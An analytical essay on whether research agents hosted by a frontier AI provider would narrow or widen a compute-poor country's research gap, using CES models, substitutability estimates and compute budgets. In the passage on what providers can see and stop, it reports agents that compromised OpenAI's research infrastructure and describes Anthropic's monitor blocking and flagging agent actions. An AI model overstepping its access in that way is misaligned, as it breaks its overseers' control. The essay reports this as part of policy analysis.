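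His fourth argument is that the estimates leave out smarter workers. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. However, the best researchers may owe some of their success to having the best projects and the most compute, and a whole company of them would have to share the same chips.

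Davidson also points out that research needs experiments, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same hardware. The best reply is that experiments can shrink only so far, because a model must be big enough to show the effect being tested. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one of Forethought's interviewees thought it might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that had tested it only on the two earlier models might have dropped a good idea. In the online discussion of his note, Davidson allowed that researchers might learn nothing from a run with a billionth of a frontier run's compute.

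Whitfill and Wu conclude that the compute bottleneck depends on whether small experiments can stand in for frontier-scale ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments must grow along with frontier runs.

Davidson also judges a ceiling below tenfold implausible, although he thinks the case for one is worth exploring. Forethought's interviews don't settle the matter. The researchers' overall estimates have a geometric mean of 5x, close to the 4.8x that the CES function gives the large lab for 900 times the labor at ρ = −0.4, so the interviews appear to support the sceptics. But Forethought assumes that software accounts for only half of AI progress, so it converts 5x for all progress into 10x for software. The CES function gives 10x at ρ = −0.2, the lower end of Davidson's preferred range.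 For the crowded lab, it gives 2.2x at ρ = −0.4 and 5.5x at ρ = −0.2.

Davidson's last argument is that AI can improve by several routes, and progress needs only one that avoids the compute bottleneck. A lab short of chips could turn to scaffolding, better data or better-designed experiments, whichever worked best. But a route that needs few experiments may yield only limited gains. Forethought concedes that improvements to a finished model may bring sharply diminishing returns unless the underlying model improves too, and that working around a shortage of compute could slow research even if it doesn't stop it.

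Epoch AI's essay on software progress argues that many past gains in algorithmic efficiency may have come from a handful of improvements whose benefit grows with training compute. A lab that can't enlarge its training runs would miss much of that benefit, even if its agents had the right ideas and tested them with little compute. The essay therefore predicts strong compute bottlenecks, but still gives about a 15% chance to software improving 100,000-fold in a year. Davidson puts the chance of a similar jump without more hardware at 10–40%, so the two estimates are closer than the arguments behind them suggest. The essay also allows that better training data may depend less on scale. A country could then use agents to improve its data with relatively little of its own compute.

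## The view that both sides gain and the compute gap decides

The lab that provides the agents can also use them to improve its own training data. It can get almost all the same help from agents that the country does.

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that an efficiency gain closes a compute gap only if it helps the side with less compute much more than the side with more. A country with a tenth of the provider's compute would need a gain ten times as large as the provider's to catch up, such as twentyfold against twofold.

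A compute-poor lab could become more efficient by inventing better methods, copying frontier labs' methods, or training its models on the outputs of frontier models. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that training on outputs narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. He doubts that inventing or copying methods favors compute-poor labs nearly as much.

### Inventing and copying

Scarcity does give a lab a reason to invent methods that save compute. A lab with few chips also loses less when a risky idea fails, because its training runs are smaller. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, developed a more compact memory for language models and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute.

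Ho still thinks the frontier labs are more likely to innovate faster. They can run more experiments, and they gain more from innovations that work best at large scale. They can also pay more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models built on the Transformer, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the scaling laws that relate performance to training compute.

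We can't tell from that history whether researchers or chips mattered more, because Google and OpenAI had many of the best researchers as well as the most chips. Ho acknowledges that some of these inventions may not have needed much compute. Access to agents would also weaken the argument from pay, because a country that can rent the provider's best agents no longer has to outbid the provider for all the talent it needs. The provider would keep its advantage in experiments and large training runs.

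Researchers have copied some AI systems quickly. Within seven months, and with little public information, a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. On one measure of accuracy, their system scored about 80%, compared with 90% for the original. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs released their own within months, some using several times less training compute.

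But a lab that learns of a new method the day a model comes out still has to train its own model, which might take three months, and the frontier advances in the meantime. Ho also points out that compute-rich labs copy from compute-poor ones, and that researchers move in both directions. For a sense of scale, he cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, though he admits that market value isn't directly comparable to research efficiency.

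Copying probably helps those with little compute more than Ho allows, since whoever is behind has more to copy. Agents could strengthen this effect by rebuilding a method from a few published hints. But agents can't shorten the training run much, and a lab that only copies never gets past the frontier.

Ho calls agents a "wildcard" in his own argument. Frontier companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research than their competitors can, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. In April 2026 he thought these gains might be noticeable but weren't yet decisive, and he expected that to change within a few years. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) had raised the same possibility in a footnote about "automated workers".

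Part of this advantage comes from inference compute, because a lab with ten times the chips can run ten times as many agents. Hosted research agents would remove that part of the advantage if the agreement gave the country as many agents per researcher as the provider uses. The calculations below assume this.

### The gap when both sides have agents

Here the provider is the large lab from the earlier example, and the recipient is the crowded lab, which has the same amount of labor but a tenth of the compute. With γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 again, the results are closer to the sceptics' view than to Davidson's.

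Without agents, the provider does research 4.1 times as fast as the recipient. That is less than the tenfold compute gap because both have the same number of researchers. The table shows what happens when both sides get the same improvement.

| What both sides get | Provider's pace | Recipient's pace | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.24 | 4.1x |
| 10x labor | 2.4 | 0.39 | 6.2x |
| 100x labor | 3.9 | 0.49 | 8.1x |
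| Unlimited labor | 5.7 | 0.57 | 10x |
| Compute multiplier of 2.3 | 1.47 | 0.43 | 3.4x |
| 10x labor and a multiplier of 2.3 | 4.3 | 0.79 | 5.5x |

Extra labor widens the research gap because the crowded lab gains less from it than the large lab does. The crowded lab gains more from a compute multiplier, which therefore narrows the gap. With unlimited labor, only compute limits either side, so the research gap equals the compute gap.

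The figure of 2.3 comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI models design experiments compared with human experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15, which would put the gap at 4.0x, to 4.37, which would put it at 2.9x. *TasteVal* measured time saved on a single chip, so treating the multiplier as equivalent to a bigger cluster is a simplification.

Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on which of the two effects is larger. Suppose agents multiply labor by a and compute by m. Doubling both inputs doubles research in this formula, so m can come out in front:

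F(mK, aL) = m · F(K, (a/m)L)

Dividing one side's pace by the other's cancels the m in front, so the gap depends only on a/m. It widens if a is larger than m and narrows if a is smaller. Agents that multiply labor tenfold would have to do ten times as much with each chip to keep the gap at 4.1x. Even the top of Jaffe and Sherburn's interval is less than half that tenfold gain, while a lab can multiply its labor simply by running more agents. If the example is roughly right, agents will probably widen the gap.

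The result depends on ρ and on how many researchers the recipient has. At ρ = −0.2, the gap starts at 3.6x, rises to 4.6x with ten times the labor, and falls to 3.3x with the multiplier. At ρ = 0, the gap stays at 3.2x whatever the agents do, as long as both sides get the same ones. A recipient with a tenth of both the labor and the compute starts 10x behind and stays there at any value of ρ. So the widening gap is a problem for countries with many good researchers and few chips.

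A provider deciding whether to share its agents faces a different comparison, between sharing and refusing, because it will use them itself either way. If the provider alone had ten times the labor, it would be 10x as fast as the recipient. Sharing the agents reduces that to 6.2x. As long as hosting them takes no chips away from the provider's own research, sharing always narrows the gap by the same factor by which it speeds up the recipient.

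### Stronger models inside the lab

The provider may keep its best agents to itself or share them only with customers it chooses. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, a company has good reason to keep it from competitors who could use it to catch up. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found that developers released several models only to selected organizations in the first five months of 2026.

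By late 2026, the models that labs kept to themselves seemed to be well ahead of the public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarizes her report as saying that the unreleased models are far more capable. One of them, a research version of Anthropic's Claude, helped the mathematician Levent Alpöge present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers. The communities behind the proof-checking software Lean say they have verified the proof.

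Employees are debating whether future frontier models should stay inside the labs permanently. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company has decided this, and that OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, a week before the Axios report. The gap between internal and public models therefore exists, but it may not last.

The delay between developing a model and releasing it has varied a great deal. Buck and Anders report in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* that OpenAI finished the first and largest stage of GPT-4's training about seven months before releasing the model, and that it kept o1 secret for ten months. They thought competition had since shortened such delays. But they expected delays to grow again if one company's AI systems sped up its research enough to put it clearly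 ahead, because it would then feel less pressure to release anything.

In the example, even a short head start can widen the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the compute multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, a provider whose internal models are three months ahead would have a multiplier of 4.6 when the recipient has 2.3. The gap would then be 4.4x instead of 3.4x, wider than before either side had agents. The trend covers less than a year, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months, so the exact figure is unreliable. But the narrowing in the table depends on both sides having equally good models.

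The provider also sees the results of its own experiments first. Pilz and colleagues observe that frontier developers have become reluctant to publish their methods. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Discoveries then spread mainly when employees change jobs, somebody leaks them or another lab finds the same thing. An agreement on model access could leave all these findings with the provider.

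The value of the secrets is uncertain. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the best way to divide training compute between a larger model and more data before Google DeepMind published it. Still, Buck and Anders think AI companies have few secrets of this kind, and they estimate that an insider's private information is worth about 2.5 months of foresight. Their estimate is for information that helps make AI safe and excludes the benefit of using new models in research, so a competitor might value the same access more highly. They add that companies will discover more in two months if research speeds up. With ten times the labor, for instance, the provider in the example would discover 2.4 times as much in two months as before.

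### A lead or a fixed threshold

A provider that fears a particular dangerous capability cares less about these gaps than about when the recipient will reach that capability. Pilz and colleagues explain how a capability can spread even while the leader stays ahead. As training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford any given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

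They illustrate this with an unnamed "Capability X". At first nobody can train a model that has it. Then the largest investor can, next a developer with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. The capability spreads even though the largest investor stays ahead at every stage. A country with a tenth of the provider's training compute can build a model with Capability X once algorithms are ten times as efficient as they were when the provider first built one, provided the improvements work equally well in smaller training runs.

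The same pattern appears in the example. One unit of research is what the provider achieved in a month before agents, and the dangerous capability is assumed to be ten units away for the recipient. The recipient reaches it in about 41 months without agents, and in about 26 if both sides have ten times the labor. By then the provider's lead has grown by about 52 units with agents, compared with 31 without them. A provider that looked only at its lead would consider this a good outcome, even though the danger arrives 15 months sooner. The example leaves out training compute and assumes that research doesn't get harder over time, so the months themselves mean little.

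Published comparisons of AI models measure the gap in both time and capability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have been on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on its index of overall capability. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the capability gap would grow to about 16 points.

The lag also depends on the threshold chosen. *How far behind are open models?* measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same. This lag is four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private tests. A lag measured on general benchmarks may therefore not predict when a recipient will reach a specific dangerous capability.

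Relative position matters more when the two sides compete directly. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take most of the profit. But a lead in research doesn't always produce an equal lead in capability. In an analysis reported by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026), the performance gap between models with large and small training budgets eventually shrinks, because the top models gain less and less from extra compute.

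A lead can also offer some protection against a capability that has already spread. The provider could use its stronger models to find and fix software flaws before anyone with a weaker model exploits them. Pilz and colleagues think this would work less well in biology, since even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one. As long as it stayed ahead and used its lead for defense, a provider worried mainly about cyberattacks could therefore accept more uplift for the recipient than one worried about biological weapons.

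## What changes when the provider runs the agents

A hosted research agent's model runs on the provider's chips, while its experiments run on the recipient's. Suppose a researcher in the recipient country asks an agent to test the compact memory for language models in a small trial. Her request and the training code go to the provider's data center, where the model generates a change to the code and sends it back. A program on the country's cluster applies the change and starts the run. When the run finishes or crashes, the program sends the log to the provider, and the model uses it to generate the next change.

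The country pays the provider to run the agent and supplies the chips for the agent's experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists July prices for Sol, then the company's flagship model, of $5 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $30 per million written. Storing text for reuse adds 25% to the price of first reading it, and each rereading then costs 90% less than the standard reading price. Suppose the agent stores 200,000 tokens of code and logs, rereads them a hundred times, and writes another 200,000 tokens. The first reading costs $1.25, the rereading $10 and the writing $6, or about $17 in all. If the agent's experiments use eight H100 chips for a day, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, they cost $384.

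A lab that runs its own agents has to run them on chips it could have used for experiments. A country that buys access to a provider's agents can keep its own chips for experiments and buy as much agent time as it can afford. If export controls prevent it from buying another H100, it can spend the money on another agent.

Agents supply some kinds of labor much more than others. When OpenAI sorted its researchers' agent use by type of work, code was the largest category in January 2026. Technical help and monitoring runs had grown notably by August, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The country would still need its own researchers to decide what to study and to correct the agents as they work.

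It would also gain from the provider's models being better than those it could run itself, however many copies it ran. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats research as a set of tasks, of which AI can do a share α and people must do the rest. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution between them, here called s, of 0.61. Even with unlimited inference compute for the agents, research capacity can't exceed what the human researchers manage alone by more than a factor of

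(1 − α)^(−1/(1−s))

The gain is at most 5.9x if the country's own open model can do half of the tasks, and at most 10.5x if the provider's model can do 60% of them. Tadepalli's model covers only cognitive labor, not experiment compute, so a queue for the cluster would reduce both gains.

### The country's compute budget

The country can divide its chips among four uses:

C = E + T + A + S

E is compute for experiments, T for final training runs, A for agents and S for serving the public. The table shows an invented split of the country's 174,000 H100-equivalents and what happens if the country moves all the freed chips to experiments.

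| Use | Country runs everything | Provider hosts the agents | Provider hosts agents and public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 73,000 | 104,000 | 148,000 |
| Agents | 31,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Final training runs | 26,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Serving the public | 44,000 | 44,000 | 0 |

In the first column, agents take 30% of research compute, which is the compute used for experiments and agents together. If the provider hosts the agents, experiments get all of the research compute instead of 70%, so experiment compute grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. In general, if self-run agents would take a share a of research compute, hosting multiplies experiment compute by 1/(1 − a). Hosting public use can increase it even more. In this split, a deal that covers both agents and public use doubles the country's experiment compute without any chips crossing the border.

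The effect on research is easiest to see in the crowded lab from the earlier example. The next table again uses γ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 and assumes that agents multiply the lab's labor by ten wherever they run.

| Research compute that self-run agents take | Rise in experiment compute from hosting | Research uplift, self-run agents | Research uplift, hosted agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05x | 1.53x | 1.6x |
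| 10% | 1.11x | 1.46x | 1.6x |
| 30% | 1.43x | 1.17x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 2x | 0.87x | 1.6x |

At 30%, the compute used by self-run agents offsets most of the crowded lab's gain from them. Above about 42%, the lab would do less research than it would without agents, and it would be better off running fewer. Hosting removes this trade-off. The large lab has more chips per researcher, so it can run more agents itself and would break even only at 69%.

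Hosting frees chips only if the country would otherwise have run agents on them. If it would have had no agents, the provider's agents add labor but leave its experiment compute unchanged. To work out what its offer adds, a provider therefore needs to know what the country would do without it. The crowded lab gains 1.6x compared with having no agents, but 1.36x compared with running equally good open models that take 30% of its research compute.

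### How much compute agents use

No frontier lab has published the share of its research compute that goes to agents. Cunningham and colleagues list existing data for each input to AI research, and for inference compute's share of R&D spending they write "No data available". Their budget rule depends on that share. Under the rule, if spending shares stay constant, using ten times as much inference compute for research raises a lab's research effort by 12% when the share is 5%, and doubles it when the share is 30%.

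*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes that companies track measures including the capital share of their AI R&D spending. The capital share would show how spending shifts from people to machines, but a provider would still need to separate spending on machines that run agents from spending on those that run experiments.

In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it has not published the share itself. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, the share must have started at 1% or less. A starting share of 0.1% would mean 10% in July, and 0.3% would mean 30%.

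The company's use of agent tokens rose only about 22-fold over the same six months. Staff may have moved to larger models, which use more compute per token, or the two figures may cover different groups of staff. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, an increase between the other two.

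Any share from July would be out of date by now, because researchers' use of agents has grown quickly. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and four times that in October. OpenAI also reports that its agents' total running time first passed its researchers' working time in June, and that by mid-August agents did 3.1 workdays for every workday done by a human.

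Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's count of around 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an AI safety project in April in which nine agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. That is about $22.50 per agent-hour, which gives a rough price for the work of the agents on the internal platform.

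At $22.50 an hour each, 30,000 agents working around the clock would cost $5.9 billion a year. Anthropic's compute for training, research and internal use cost at least that much in the first half of 2026, so the agents would account for up to half of a full year's spending. If the $22.50 is a customer price and the hardware costs only 15% of that, the share drops below 8%. The $18,000 may cover the agents' experiments as well as their thinking, which would make both shares too high. Agents on other platforms would raise both shares.

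Another pair of figures points to a similar upper limit. Raj reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute and about 12% of its compute for AI-driven R&D. If the AI-driven compute is part of the total, it can't have been more than about half, because otherwise the safety work within it would have used more compute than all of the company's safety work combined.

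The country can make its own estimate from its number of researchers. For a thousand researchers at OpenAI's October median, the $600 million annual bill would pay for about 34,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour, a third of the country's research compute in the budget above. If serving costs are again 15% of the price, the same work needs only about 5,100 chips, or 5%. Across this range, hosting would multiply experiment compute by between 1.05 and 1.49.

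So 30% looks high for typical use in October 2026, but agent use is growing fast, and some researchers use agents far more than the median researcher does. If all thousand researchers used agents as much as OpenAI's researcher at the 90th percentile, they would need about 49,000 chips even at the lower cost, nearly half of the research compute.

There is some evidence that this labor produces progress. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and its best guess was that AI itself had helped. The estimate may hold only for well-specified tasks that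 a program or a model can grade, and it comes from a company with many chips for experiments. OpenAI found that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its compute supply was growing too, whereas the country would have the extra labor without the extra chips.

### When the provider supplies machines too

The division of labor holds only as long as the provider runs the model and nothing else. GPT-5.6 is already a slight exception, because it can write small programs that run in memory on OpenAI's servers to coordinate tools and filter their output. These programs save the customer some data processing, but they can't replace a training run.

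If the provider attaches eight H100s to each hosted agent, small experiments no longer have to wait for the country's cluster. A fleet the size of Anthropic's would come with 240,000 chips, more than the country owns. The country could then use 414,000 chips and the provider would have 1.5 million left, so the provider's compute advantage would shrink from a factor of ten to 3.6. A provider could make such an offer without thinking of it as a transfer of compute, because a machine for each agent looks like part of the product.

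In hosted fine-tuning, the recipient sends examples and the provider uses its own compute to train one of its models further on them. The recipient gets a model suited to its purpose without using its own chips, but the model stays on the provider's hardware, so the recipient loses it if the provider ends the service. With a rented training service, the recipient decides how to train a model and the provider's cluster does the computation. If the recipient can also download the finished model, it has in effect rented part of a cluster, and its shortage of chips limits its training only to the extent that the rental agreement restricts how much compute it can use.

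These services matter most for research that needs little compute per trial. OpenAI tests its models on research tasks such as optimizing training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. An agent with a good machine attached could do the smaller tasks of this kind entirely on the provider's hardware. It couldn't test whether a finding holds in a large run unless the provider supplied far more compute.

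The provider may not have much compute to spare. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarizes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's inference capacity. If that continues, every hosted agent will use chips that could have served a paying customer or the provider's own research. Sharing agents would then narrow the research gap more than in the earlier comparison, because it would also slow the provider down.

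### What providers sell, and to whom

Many potential recipients can buy research agents without an agreement. OpenAI put three sizes of GPT-5.6 on general sale in July 2026. The last column of the table gives their scores on OpenAI's own index of AI research tasks. The previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 41.7% on that index.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Score on AI research tasks |
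|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 | $30 | 57.9% |
| Terra | $2.50 | $15 | 56.3% |
| Luna | $1 | $6 | 41.9% |

Terra costs half as much as Sol and scores almost as well. A provider that withheld only its flagship model would therefore deny users little capability on these tasks. But the seller reported these scores, and they may not cover longer projects, where a stronger model would have a larger advantage.

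A customer can also buy more agents per task. GPT-5.6's "ultra" setting runs four agents in parallel by default, and developers can build something similar through OpenAI's API. More agents use more tokens, so the customer pays more. Other frontier models cost more than their predecessors. The newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost about twice as much as the previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.8.

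Providers also limit who can use which capabilities. Of those two Anthropic models, only Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which screen requests for dangerous content. OpenAI offers more of its models' defensive cyber capabilities to people and organizations that verify their identity. From September 2026, it required individual members to log in with a hardware security key to keep access to its most cyber-capable models. In the same announcement, the company said it was taking further steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions", but it named no countries.

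These limits affect what a provider can bargain with. A country that can already buy Sol at $30 per million tokens has little reason to accept restraint in return for it. The provider would have to offer something that isn't on general sale, such as an unreleased model, guaranteed capacity or a much lower price. A country on the excluded list has more to gain from a deal, since it would otherwise have to use open models or try to get around the ban, perhaps by buying access through a company elsewhere. The ban therefore works only if the provider checks who is behind an account.

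### What the provider can see and stop

A provider that hosts the agents keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and can count every token a recipient uses. It can also give the recipient some of the agents' speed without revealing its own methods. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted the causes of its speedup from METR's report partly because they could give others "a roadmap".

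The provider can also learn a lot about the recipient's research. An agent that fixes a crashed run has to read the code and the log, which can reveal the size of the model, the number of chips and how well the training is going. Anthropic's internal monitoring shows that a company can check agents on a large scale. According to Raj, a monitor checks every action by agents on Anthropic's main platform before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. Of more than a billion decisions in August, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. The system also flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50.

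But Anthropic has access to its own staff, code and plans, so it can more easily tell what an agent is supposed to be doing. With a foreign recipient, the provider would have to infer the purpose of the research from the requests. Faster training code looks the same whether the recipient uses it for a model the agreement allows or for one it forbids. The recipient could also use hosted agents only for harmless work, which would free its best people for a secret project, and the provider would see nothing suspicious in the logs.

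Some customers also arrange for the provider to store less of their data. OpenAI designed GPT-5.6's in-memory programs to work with Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store the customer's data. Companies want this to protect their secrets, and a government would have even more reason to ask for it. A provider that agreed could still count tokens and screen requests as they came in, but it would have far fewer records to review if it became suspicious later.

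A provider can shut off the agents more easily than it can interpret their work, but the recipient's chips keep running. Researchers can redirect compute quickly, as OpenAI's restrictions on its own research show. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the containers (isolated software environments) that it used for training. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. OpenAI could stop these experiments because it ran them on its own machines, but a provider that runs only the agents' models can't stop experiments on the recipient's chips.

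On August 7, OpenAI restricted its model Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips allocated to this work, and that the total allocation fell by about 2%. OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses".

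A recipient that loses its hosted agents could likewise switch to open models. In the crowded lab, if these were as good as the provider's and took 30% of research compute, the uplift would fall from 1.6x to 1.17x. The lab's research would slow by about a quarter but still be faster than before it had any agents. Weaker open models would reduce the uplift further.

The provider can't take back what the recipient has already learned. After a year at 1.6x, the crowded lab has done as much research as it would have in about 19 months at its old pace, and it keeps those extra seven months of progress if the provider shuts off the agents. Some results, such as faster training code, continue to save compute after the shutoff.

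The shutoff could still hurt more than the formula implies, because a lab reorganizes itself around its agents. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as people turned to agents for help, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A country that had lost this kind of support would have to rebuild it before its researchers could work as fast as they did before they had agents.

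## What the estimates of substitutability show

When the provider runs the agents, the country can have far more cognitive labor than its own chips could support. How much research that labor produces depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor. The calculations so far have mostly used 0.7, a figure from American factories. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate for AI labs themselves. One of their results implies that agents could nearly make up for the country's missing chips, but the other, from the same data, implies that more agents would add nothing.

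### What a change in prices reveals

Whitfill and Wu adapt Oberfield and Raval's method, using labs' responses to the price of compute relative to wages instead of factories' responses to local wages. If w is the wage and r the price of a unit of compute, the CES function implies that the cheapest mix is

K/L = [γ/(1−γ)]^σ · (w/r)^σ

or, in logarithms,

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

So σ is the slope of the line that relates compute per employee to relative prices.

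If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a lab with a σ of 1 doubles its compute per employee, and compute's share of its budget stays the same. With a σ of 2.58, the lab buys six times as much compute per employee, and compute's share rises. With a σ of zero, compute per employee stays the same, and compute's share falls.

Whitfill and Wu use data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They give each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope. They assume that AI contributed no cognitive labor before 2025, so L is the number of employees.

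### The same spending, read two ways

With research compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes. But as a lab's best models grow, it may need ever larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second regression, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab has enough compute to run, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

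The same accounts can support both answers, as a hypothetical lab illustrates. Its wages stay constant while the price of a unit of compute falls by 90%. Over the same period, its compute per employee and the size of its largest training run both grow a hundredfold.

| Input | Price relative to wages | Quantity per employee | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | falls to a tenth | rises 100x | 2 |
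| Near-frontier experiments | rises 10x | stays the same | 0 |

In both rows, the lab's spending on compute rises tenfold relative to its spending on wages. If raw compute is what matters, the lab bought much more compute after it became cheap and used it in place of people. If frontier-size experiments are what matter, the lab kept buying them after they became ten times as expensive, presumably because it couldn't do without them.

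Real labs' accounts broadly fit this pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. The pattern is weaker in recent years, though. A reader discussing an earlier version of the paper online noted that research compute per employee had not risen much since 2018, so labs' behavior gave less support to the second answer than it first seemed to.

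Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Some third factor, such as researchers getting better at using compute, may have raised both wages and compute per employee. To address this, the fifth row uses variation in the local wages of skilled workers instead of variation in the labs' own wages.

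None of the estimates in the second column is close to 1, while those in the first column are less stable. With data only from 2020 onwards, the estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of about 0.65, so it is compatible with complements as well as substitutes. The paper describes all its checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above 1.

The margins of error are also wider than they first appear. When Whitfill and Wu simulate noise in their data, the standard errors of the main estimates rise to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for experiments. The 95% intervals are then roughly 1.3 to 3.9 for raw compute and up to about 0.7 for experiments. The factory figure therefore just fits within the interval for experiments, which is the pessimistic estimate.

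### What the country would gain at each value

The next table shows the earlier example with these values. The large lab again has ten times the compute of the crowded lab and the same number of researchers, and the weights are still equal.

| σ | Large lab, 10x labor | Crowded lab, 10x labor | Crowded lab, 100x labor | Gap when both have 10x labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 7.7x | 72x | 1.3x |
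| 0.89 | 2.9x | 2.5x | 5.4x | 4.0x |
| 0.7 | 2.4x | 1.6x | 2.0x | 6.2x |
| 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x | 10x |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is 2.58, scarce compute puts no ceiling on what a lab gains from agents, and a lab with few chips gains more than a lab with many. Labor accounts for most of the research output in the lab with few chips, so multiplying labor has a larger effect there. When both labs have ten times the labor, a tenfold gap in compute produces a research gap of only 1.3x. A provider that believed this estimate would have to treat access to its agents as nearly equivalent to a shipment of chips.

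If σ is zero, the crowded lab gains nothing from agents. A recipient with spare chips and too few people would still gain until it had enough labor to use those chips. The most valuable part of the deal could then be having the provider take over serving the public, which would free chips for experiments. In the budget from the previous section, this would raise the number of chips a country without agents has for experiments from 104,000 to 148,000. The uplift would be 1.42x, all of it from the freed chips.

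The bottom row also assumes that the country works at the provider's scale. With smaller training runs, it would be less short of experiments.

### The extrapolation factor

Labs don't have to run every experiment at full size. Whitfill and Wu write the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x · K/T

where K is research compute, T is the compute of frontier training and x is the extrapolation factor, the gain from learning about large models through small runs. Suppose a lab has as much research compute as training compute. It can afford one frontier-size experiment, so x is 1 if nothing smaller is informative. If runs a thousandth of that size predict the result accurately, it can do a thousand experiments, and x is 1,000.

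Nobody has measured x for these companies, but the regression doesn't need it as long as it stays fixed. One useful experiment costs r · T/x, and putting this price into the earlier formula gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1−σ) · ln T − (1−σ) · ln x + constant

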